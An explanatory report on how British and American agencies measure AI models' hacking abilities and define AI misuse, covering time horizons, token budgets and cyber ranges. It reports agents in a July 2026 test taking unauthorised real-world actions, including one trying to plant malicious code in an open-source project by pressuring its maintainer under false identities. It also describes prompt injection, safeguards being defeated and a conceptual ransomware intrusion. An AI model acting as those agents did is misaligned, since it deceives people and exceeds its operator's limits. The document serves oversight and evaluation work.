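# How governments track the hacking abilities of AI models and detect their misuse

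## What governments need to know about AI and hacking

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, can search software for weaknesses and write code that exploits them. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a command line, so that it takes many steps towards a goal by itself; a model set up this way is called an agent. A model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to break into, control or damage computer systems, or to help someone do so. Defenders want much the same skills, because they have to find weaknesses before they can repair them, so a government that tried to remove the capability from every model would also deprive its own defenders of it.

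Since 2023 several governments, especially the British and American ones, have set up teams to measure how well AI models can hack. Their cyber security agencies look for signs that someone has used a model this way. Both jobs are easier to understand if you know what an attack consists of.

### An ordinary intrusion

The UK government paper *Common Cyber Attacks* divides an attack into four stages. Highland Council's leaflet for organisations, *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, lists them as survey, delivery, breach and affect. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort a food wholesaler with two hundred employees.

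The survey mostly involves reading. The group collects staff names from social media, works out the firm's email format, and scans its internet-facing machines to learn what software they run. A model with a search tool can do nearly all of this, and can repeat it for a thousand other firms with little extra effort.

For delivery, the group has to send something to a weak point in the firm. It might email an accounts clerk a link to a fake login page, or send a specially built request to a remote-access server that the firm forgot to update. A model can write the email in any major language, using details from the survey. It can also study the manufacturer's published repair for the server, infer what flaw the repair closes, and write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to gain access. A flaw that is still unknown to the people who could repair it is called a zero-day, and finding one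 has traditionally been specialist work.

The breach itself may take seconds. The clerk types her password into the fake page and the group logs in as her.

Everything after that belongs to the affect stage, which is often the longest. The clerk's account gives access to little besides invoices, so the intruder looks for other passwords on her machine and uses them to reach further machines (lateral movement). The intruder also looks for a mistake in the firm's settings that will turn an ordinary account into an administrator's (privilege escalation). As administrator, the intruder copies the customer records, wipes the backups, encrypts the servers and leaves a ransom note. The Highland Council leaflet warns that attackers are much harder to detect and remove once they have full access.

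The difference between helping a person and replacing one matters most in this last stage. The output of each command determines what to try next, so a skilled human has to spend hours reading and typing. A chatbot can advise that person, while an agent can type the commands itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to measure how far a model has moved from advising to acting. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and in AI work on a model together to find the smallest amount of human input an agent needs to finish a task. A hacking test does not normally cover other parts of the crime, such as choosing a victim who will pay and collecting the money without getting caught.

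### Four questions

Public discussion of AI and hacking tends to conflate four questions: what a model can do, what it tends to do without being asked, who is using it to attack, and what harm results. Researchers usually call the first capability and the second propensity. Both can be studied in a laboratory, although propensity is harder to study because testers have to give an agent a harmless task and watch whether it hacks without being asked. To learn who is attacking, officials need evidence from outside the laboratory, such as an AI company's customer records or the traces left on a victim's machines. Evidence of harm comes from the victims, who may not notice it.

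An episode from July 2026 partly answers each question. AISI had set AI agents a cyber security challenge, with access to the live internet and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which is software with public code, often maintained by volunteers. It used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

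On capability, the episode shows that an agent could plan and attempt this kind of deception, but not that it could have broken into the wholesaler, and the one attempt described here failed. The measured propensity, about 8% of runs, applies only to that challenge under those conditions, and Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading it as a failure rate for products on sale. The episode provides no evidence about who is using models to attack, because there was no attacker. The 122 runs would have come out the same whether or not a ransomware group was using the same model that week. Harm was avoided partly because one volunteer was alert, so its absence here is a poor basis for predicting the next case.

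An AI agent that never strayed from its task would still be very useful to a criminal, because the criminal would set the task. The number of victims isn't a measure of what AI models can do either. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses, or roughly 612,000, reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The true figure may be higher, because the survey covers only what organisations identified and were willing to report. The total also doesn't separate attacks that involved an AI model from those that didn't, so if it rose next year, AI would be one of several possible explanations.

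### Who does the looking

No single body works on all four questions. In Britain and the United States, one kind of institution does most of the model testing and another does most of the network defence, with intelligence agencies involved in both.

- AISI, founded in November 2023, is the UK government's research team for advanced AI. It tests frontier models before and after release, and works out with the country's cyber security experts which kinds of AI-driven attack could do serious damage.
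- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) describes it as the UK's technical authority for cyber security; in practice it advises organisations on defence and helps with serious incidents.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until autumn 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the US government's testing centre for AI. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out.
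- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency. It has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, and under Executive Order 14409 it uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian US agency that helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. It also receives reports of cyber incidents.
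- The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which obliges makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The American testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, dropping the word "safety", as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", and CAISI became CAISSI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the term "SI agents" in an American document does not imply that the agents are cleverer than people. Agencies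 do not have to revise older documents, and both sets of names remain in use.

Responsibilities within the US government may also shift. In October 2026, The Information reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, and a White House official attributed this to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

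### Two senses of misuse

"Misuse" can mean that a person directs a model to attack, as when the extortion group gives an agent the wholesaler's address and tells it to break in. In a broader sense, it also covers attacks that nobody told the agent to make, as in AISI's July runs. In such cases the agent may still be doing the job its operator gave it, but by a method the operator never approved.

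NIST, the NSA and CISA gave the uninstructed kind an official name on 16 October 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. An "SI control incident", or AI control incident in plain terms, occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it stopped short of that but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains how control incidents differ from the incidents that cyber security law already covers. In those, the target is a computer system or the information on it, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. A control incident need not involve hacking, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment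 would qualify. When an agent breaks into somebody else's network, the event is a control incident for its operator and a cyber security incident for the victim.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, according to the wording reproduced in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Suppose an operator's agent reads a web page in which a stranger has hidden commands (a prompt injection), and the agent obeys them and attacks another company. The agencies treat the attack as instructed because the stranger directed it, even though the operator didn't want it.

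This makes sense for finding the cause. After a prompt injection, investigators should look for whoever planted the instructions, whereas after an uninstructed attack they need to examine the agent and the controls around it. But the third company has suffered the same intrusion in both cases and may be unable to tell them apart. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. The article also counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. Mitiga sells security services, which is a reason for some caution about the changes it wants, but the point about the victim's position still holds.

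Governments have not settled on how to classify AI misuse. The UK AI Security Institute treats "cyber misuse" and "autonomous systems" as separate research areas, but the second includes misuse that escalates out of control as well as harmful action without meaningful human oversight. NIST is considering new guidance with one part on cyber security incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another that would group misuse with malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Anyone comparing incident counts from two governments first needs to check what each one counted.

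The distinction also affects where officials should look for evidence. A person who directs a model through a company's service leaves an account and a record of requests. When an agent acts alone, its operator usually has the fullest record and may be the only party able to know that an attack took place.

### The parts of a test

Governments have done more public work on capability than on the other three questions. A capability result means little unless the reader knows how testers set up the test. In a simple test, a practice web server holds a file that only its administrator may read, and the model has to recover a random string of characters from that file. Hackers have long trained on such puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges.

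The testers first choose a model, and the exact version matters because a developer may have several before release. Then they need a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In our example, the scaffold tells the model about the server, runs the command the model writes, returns the result, and repeats. The quality of the scaffold can change the score a great deal. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a public set of software repair tasks by almost 40% over the best models with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI is unsure why. The size of the effect may differ for hacking tasks.

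A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Scanning a server produces pages of output that the model has to read, so it can use up its budget partway through a promising attack. The testers will then record a failure, even though a patient attacker with more money might have succeeded.

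The goal includes all the information the model is given at the start. The task is much easier if the testers supply the server's source code, or hint at which program contains the flaw, than if they supply only an address.

Scoring in our example is automatic and depends on whether the model submits the right string. On longer tasks, testers may give credit for each stage reached. Partly by chance, the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute repeats each task ten times for each model unless it states otherwise. The average success rate over those attempts can differ greatly from the chance of succeeding at least once. If a model succeeds one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% figure is relevant to an attacker who can retry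 unnoticed, while an attacker whose first mistake will trigger an alarm has only a 10% chance.

Finally, the testers decide whether to leave on the safeguards, which are the refusals and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks. A model that refuses to attack the practice server will score zero whatever its skill, so testers need the safeguards off to measure that skill. CAISI said in May 2026, when it had completed more than 40 evaluations, that developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, testers can measure how much work it takes to get past them. For certain kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a score with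 the safeguards off is still relevant to what a determined attacker could get from the public version.

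## Isolated hacking tasks and the trend in task length

AISI first tested models' hacking skills in 2023 by asking the models questions in a chat window, and later moved to problems that an agent has to solve by taking actions. Each of these narrow cyber tasks is a self-contained capture-the-flag challenge, like the practice web server described above, in which the agent has to recover a string called the "flag". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists the skills tested as vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography.

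Parts of the attack on the food wholesaler would make good narrow tasks, such as inferring the flaw from the manufacturer's repair (reverse engineering) and using the flaw to gain access (exploitation). But a narrow task tests only one or a few such skills at a time. It doesn't require the agent to search machine after machine until it finds an administrator's password. AISI tests that separately, on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

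### Four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models.

| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
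| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The labels are approximate. In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute equated apprentice level with less than one year of experience.

The best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% on average by late 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

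The 50% and the 73% aren't directly comparable, because AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels, but up to 50 million on the practitioner and expert levels in its charts of April 2026. The expert level may also have too few tasks for a precise score. If AISI computed the 73% on about as many expert tasks as the eight in the table, a single task could move it by 12 points. A rising average can also hide losses on individual tasks. AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

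Percentages are an awkward way to measure how fast models are improving. They stop at 100, and they don't show whether a rise from 9% to 50% on apprentice tasks is a bigger step than a rise from 0% to 73% on expert tasks. AISI therefore also expresses a model's ability as a length of time.

### How a time horizon is computed

The method comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model takes or how long it can work unattended.

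AISI first assigns each narrow task the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. For over a third of the tasks, it timed experts at work. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. The testers then run the model on every task several times and record how often it succeeds.

Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

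p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. Two later papers that use the method, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) and *Think Fast* (2026), write the curve in this form. The formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to work out by hand. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

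Suppose the curve that best fits a model's results has h = 64 minutes and β = 1. The model would then succeed on 80% of 16-minute tasks, half of 64-minute tasks and 20% of tasks lasting a little over four hours, so its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes and its 80% horizon 16 minutes. If the curve were steeper, with β = 2, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be 64. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

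AISI has published less detail about its own curve. Its trends report credits METR with the methodology, and AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, mentions a "penalised-logistic fit". Such a penalty makes extreme values of h and β less likely, which is useful when a model has failed at almost nothing, but the post does not give the size of the penalty. AISI also repeats the calculation 1,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and reports the spread to show how much a result depends on the particular ones used.

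AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. Models fail at some things people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard, so the 16-minute figure would not apply to a different kind of task, such as choosing which of the wholesaler's staff to deceive.

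### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI estimates how quickly horizons double by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models of their time, plotted against release date. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested that spring, were well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

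Few models define the curve, so AISI checked how much depended on each. Leaving out any single model moved the pre-Mythos estimate to no less than 4.1 months and no more than 5.0. Taking 16 minutes as a starting point, the different doubling times lead to these horizons:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 16 minutes after one year | 16 minutes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
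| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 2.0 hours | 15.4 hours |

With a doubling time of 4.1 months instead of 5.0, the projected task length after two years is about twice as long. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and the difference between the projections in the last column is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

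Some of the apparent near-doubling in the speed of progress over the winter of 2025–26 probably comes from the different starting dates of the first two estimates. The trend that AISI published with the 8-month figure went back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate leaves out everything before late 2024. Other researchers also get faster growth when they drop the early years. The security research firm Lyptus Research, whose study involved ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, and AISI calculates one of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's later results. The evidence is therefore better for an acceleration around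 2024 than for one between November 2025 and February 2026.

Estimates of the horizon differ much more than estimates of its growth rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) looks back on a June 2025 study that used five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to AISI's later figure. But the best models in that study had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, whereas AISI put the frontier at over an hour by mid-2025. Peters gave each model a single attempt and used different tasks from AISI's. Because estimates for the same generation of models can differ tenfold, a statement such as "AI can now do one-hour hacking tasks" has little meaning without the name of the test. The growth rate is less sensitive to such choices, since a test that is too hard by a constant factor lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion.

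But all these studies follow METR's method and share its assumptions, including that difficulty for a model rises with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 of METR's software tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbed steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nobody has shown that hacking tasks behave the same way. If they do, part of the rapid growth in 2025 came from the range where longer tasks are barely harder, and the later gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, at greater lengths, were harder to make than the doubling times imply.

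### When a model stops failing

A logistic fit requires some tasks that the model fails. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

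It is impossible to tell from results like these where the model's success rate starts to drop, because a curve that falls at 50 hours fits them about as well as one that falls at 500. The data still set a lower bound on the horizon but hardly any upper bound, and AISI's error bars for the two models extend far upwards. Researchers call such a test saturated.

A model that solves all six tasks may still fail other long tasks. For example, a model that can solve 80% of all eight-to-twelve-hour hacking tasks and always fails the rest would solve every task in a random set of six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Repeating the attempts would not show that it fails other tasks, because the six tasks stay the same. The lengths of these six tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has timed few people on them.

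METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR omits any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours when fitting the trend. This keeps meaningless values out of the curve, but it also excludes the newest models, which governments most want to know about.

AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit and a deliberately simple scaffold hold scores down, which lets AISI put models from different years on one chart. AISI openly accepts that the chart therefore understates what current models can do.

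### What the token limit hides

The understatement matters because real attackers don't face a similar limit. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, reran some of their private hacking tasks with far higher token limits. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A ransomware group that hopes to extort a wholesaler can afford many times that amount.

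About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop. To illustrate the danger of testing with too small a budget, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. An official who saw only the lower figure might dismiss a capability that they would monitor if they saw the higher one.

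Newer models gain the most from larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and feedback after each submission on whether the flag was correct. Across the hacking tests and the study's other subjects, newer models generally used large budgets to solve harder tasks and to solve tasks more reliably. A small fixed budget therefore understates newer models' abilities more than older models', which makes the measured trend too flat.

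Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap of 2.5 million tokens also cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. Those tasks determine where the horizon lies. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a person would take with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve the task. The tokens needed rose in proportion to that time or somewhat more slowly.

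When AISI recalculated the 80% horizon at 50 million tokens, the estimate for one recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the estimate for the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year of releases was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million tokens. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, it would shrink to about 2.9 months. The two trends cover different periods, so this figure only illustrates how much a token budget chosen for convenience can change the apparent speed of progress.

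The fourteen-hour frontier figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the longest task measured. The two-hour frontier figure looks low given the near-perfect scores on eight-hour tasks that AISI had reported in May. AISI may have taken it from a trend line through several models, which may lie well below the best of them. The penalty used in the fit may also lower extreme horizon estimates.

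A better single number may not exist. METR (2026) argues that a plain score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure has to account for spending when the returns are high. Returns are clearly high on hacking tasks. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is looking for the smallest budget above which more spending doesn't let a model solve harder tasks.

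### After saturation

Public hacking tests have the same problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a co-founder of the security company Armadin calls public benchmarks "totally saturated" and says the company's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells attack testing by AI agents, so it benefits if people think ordinary tests are worthless.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a suite the best models have nearly mastered can still confirm that another model has reached a given level, or show that an update has made a model worse. AISI used its 70 tasks this way in July 2026, when it compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. The tasks could measure GLM-5.2's ability quite precisely because it still failed many of them.

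By the end of 2026, the published doubling time of 4.7 months was out of date for the best models, because AISI had fitted that trend before Mythos Preview was public. AISI's list of posts on 25 November 2026 showed no new estimate of cyber time horizons after the mid-2026 analysis of token budgets. In December, AISI said that progress since April had been striking and that it saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI was reporting results from a new, harder cyber range, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and such results can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

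### The American scale

CAISSI doesn't use human times in its published comparisons. While it was still called CAISI, it set out its method in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The method, item response theory, comes from the analysis of school and psychological tests, where neither the ability of the pupils nor the difficulty of the questions is known beforehand. CAISI estimates both from the same table of results:

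p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance of success. A task that strong models fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. METR's formula is similar but uses the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task in place of δ.

CAISI plots the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 20% chance at a task has odds of one to four. A model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to four, or a 71% chance. CAISI then draws a straight line through the frontier models since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The slope measures how quickly the odds improve, but converting it into AISI's doubling time requires knowing how long the tasks take people.

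This approach avoids the expense of timing experts and the guesswork of estimates. It also lets CAISI combine several tests, including two older ones, and place a model on the scale even if it has taken only some of them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, placed the Chinese model using a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide. The drawback is that the points have no everyday meaning. A minister can picture a task that takes a specialist a day, but can't tell from a score of "400 points" what a model could do to a company.

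Giving each model one score also treats hacking as a single ability, and CAISI's own results cast doubt on that. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap that chance could explain. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build working exploits for known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. An official worried about new exploits would draw different conclusions from these results than one worried about general hacking skill, and the combined scale would not show either of them why.

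The two governments' token limits are also hard to compare. AISI counts every token the model reads or writes. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on its capture-the-flag test. It counted all output and 23% of new input, plus 2% of all input, including repeats. The weights make a large difference because an agent rereads its own history at every step. For example, a run might use 100,000 tokens of output and 10 million of input, of which only 200,000 are new. AISI would count 10.1 million tokens, so the run would hit its 2.5-million limit long before the end. CAISI would count about 350,000 and let the run continue.

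Item response theory can't measure the ability of a model that solves every task, because the best estimate would be infinite, as would the model's time horizon. CAISI's two main hacking tests were not yet saturated in July 2026, since no model in the GLM-5.2 assessment scored above 71% on either.

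## Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range gives an agent a whole simulated network and a distant goal, to test whether it could carry an attack all the way through a company. AISI's time horizons and CAISI's ability scale can't show this, because in a narrow task the testers have already chosen the target and made sure that a way to the flag exists. In a range, the agent has no such help, like an intruder who has just logged in as the wholesaler's accounts clerk. It must choose which of many machines to examine first, keep track of which password opened what, and work out whether a command failed because of a wrong idea or a typo.

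Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix errors that their own actions caused. Irregular builds its test scenarios around attack trees, which are diagrams of what an attacker needs before each step can work. It argues that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk because they hide these failures. That seems backwards, because a model that passes the single tasks but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores suggest.

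An unreliable agent is also less likely to finish a longer chain. With a 90% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and no retries, an agent would finish the chain about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can usually try again, so they would do better than this if they notice their mistakes. Even so, a fairly modest improvement at the individual steps can greatly raise the completion rate on a range.

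### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts without login details and must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit that AISI sets when it calculates time horizons.

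In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average shows progress long before any model finishes, but some steps are much harder than others, so it isn't a percentage of the work done.

The averages for older models are also less certain. AISI gave Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 only five runs each at the full budget, and stopped GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. Models got further with larger budgets, so some of the gap between the oldest and newest models on AISI's chart comes from the oldest models' smaller budgets.

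Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Ranges generally have this weakness, because a model that fails at an early step can't show whether it could have completed later ones.

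AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. According to AISI's May post on time horizons, this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The product's name had not changed, so a government that had tested only the April version would have had an out-of-date result and no new release to indicate this.

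Reported success counts differ for GPT-5.5, the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's report on AISI's first evaluation of the model gives 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. In that post, AISI explains the new figures for Mythos Preview but not the change for GPT-5.5. It may have repeated some attempts, tested a later version or corrected a score. The discrepancy is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only ten attempts.

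### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones suggest that a model would succeed about 30% of the time over a very large number of attempts, but many other success rates could easily produce the same result. An exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson method) for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

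The calculation is simpler when every attempt succeeds. The chance of 12 successes in 12 attempts is p¹², which equals 2.5% when p is about 74%, so the interval runs from about 74% to 100%. The table applies the method to results from all three AISI ranges, including Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026.

| Range | Model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
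| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

Officials can tell from one success that a model is able to finish the attack, but ten attempts are far too few to estimate how often it would succeed or to rank two models that both succeed sometimes.

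For example, the earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of ten attempts and the later version in 6 of ten. If the two versions were equally able, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Successes on Cooling Tower also rose, from none to three. If the April version also had ten attempts there, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. Together, the results on the two ranges make a real improvement more likely but don't prove it.

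These calculations assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, so testers must restore the network each time. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had made against the same target. On a range, progress left over from earlier attempts would inflate later scores. Such remnants are also a danger to companies that only partly clean up after an intrusion.

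### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through the network, so they knew that a solution existed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) describes AISI's next published range, which has stronger security controls and, like a real company's network, no deliberately planted route.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the security design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the review found no complete route to the goal.

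According to Help Net Security, the network has three separate Windows environments, for corporate work, management, and research and development, each with its own accounts and permissions. Staff log in through a single sign-on system, and administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Endpoint protection software runs automatically and looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

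The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the network. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research environment's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

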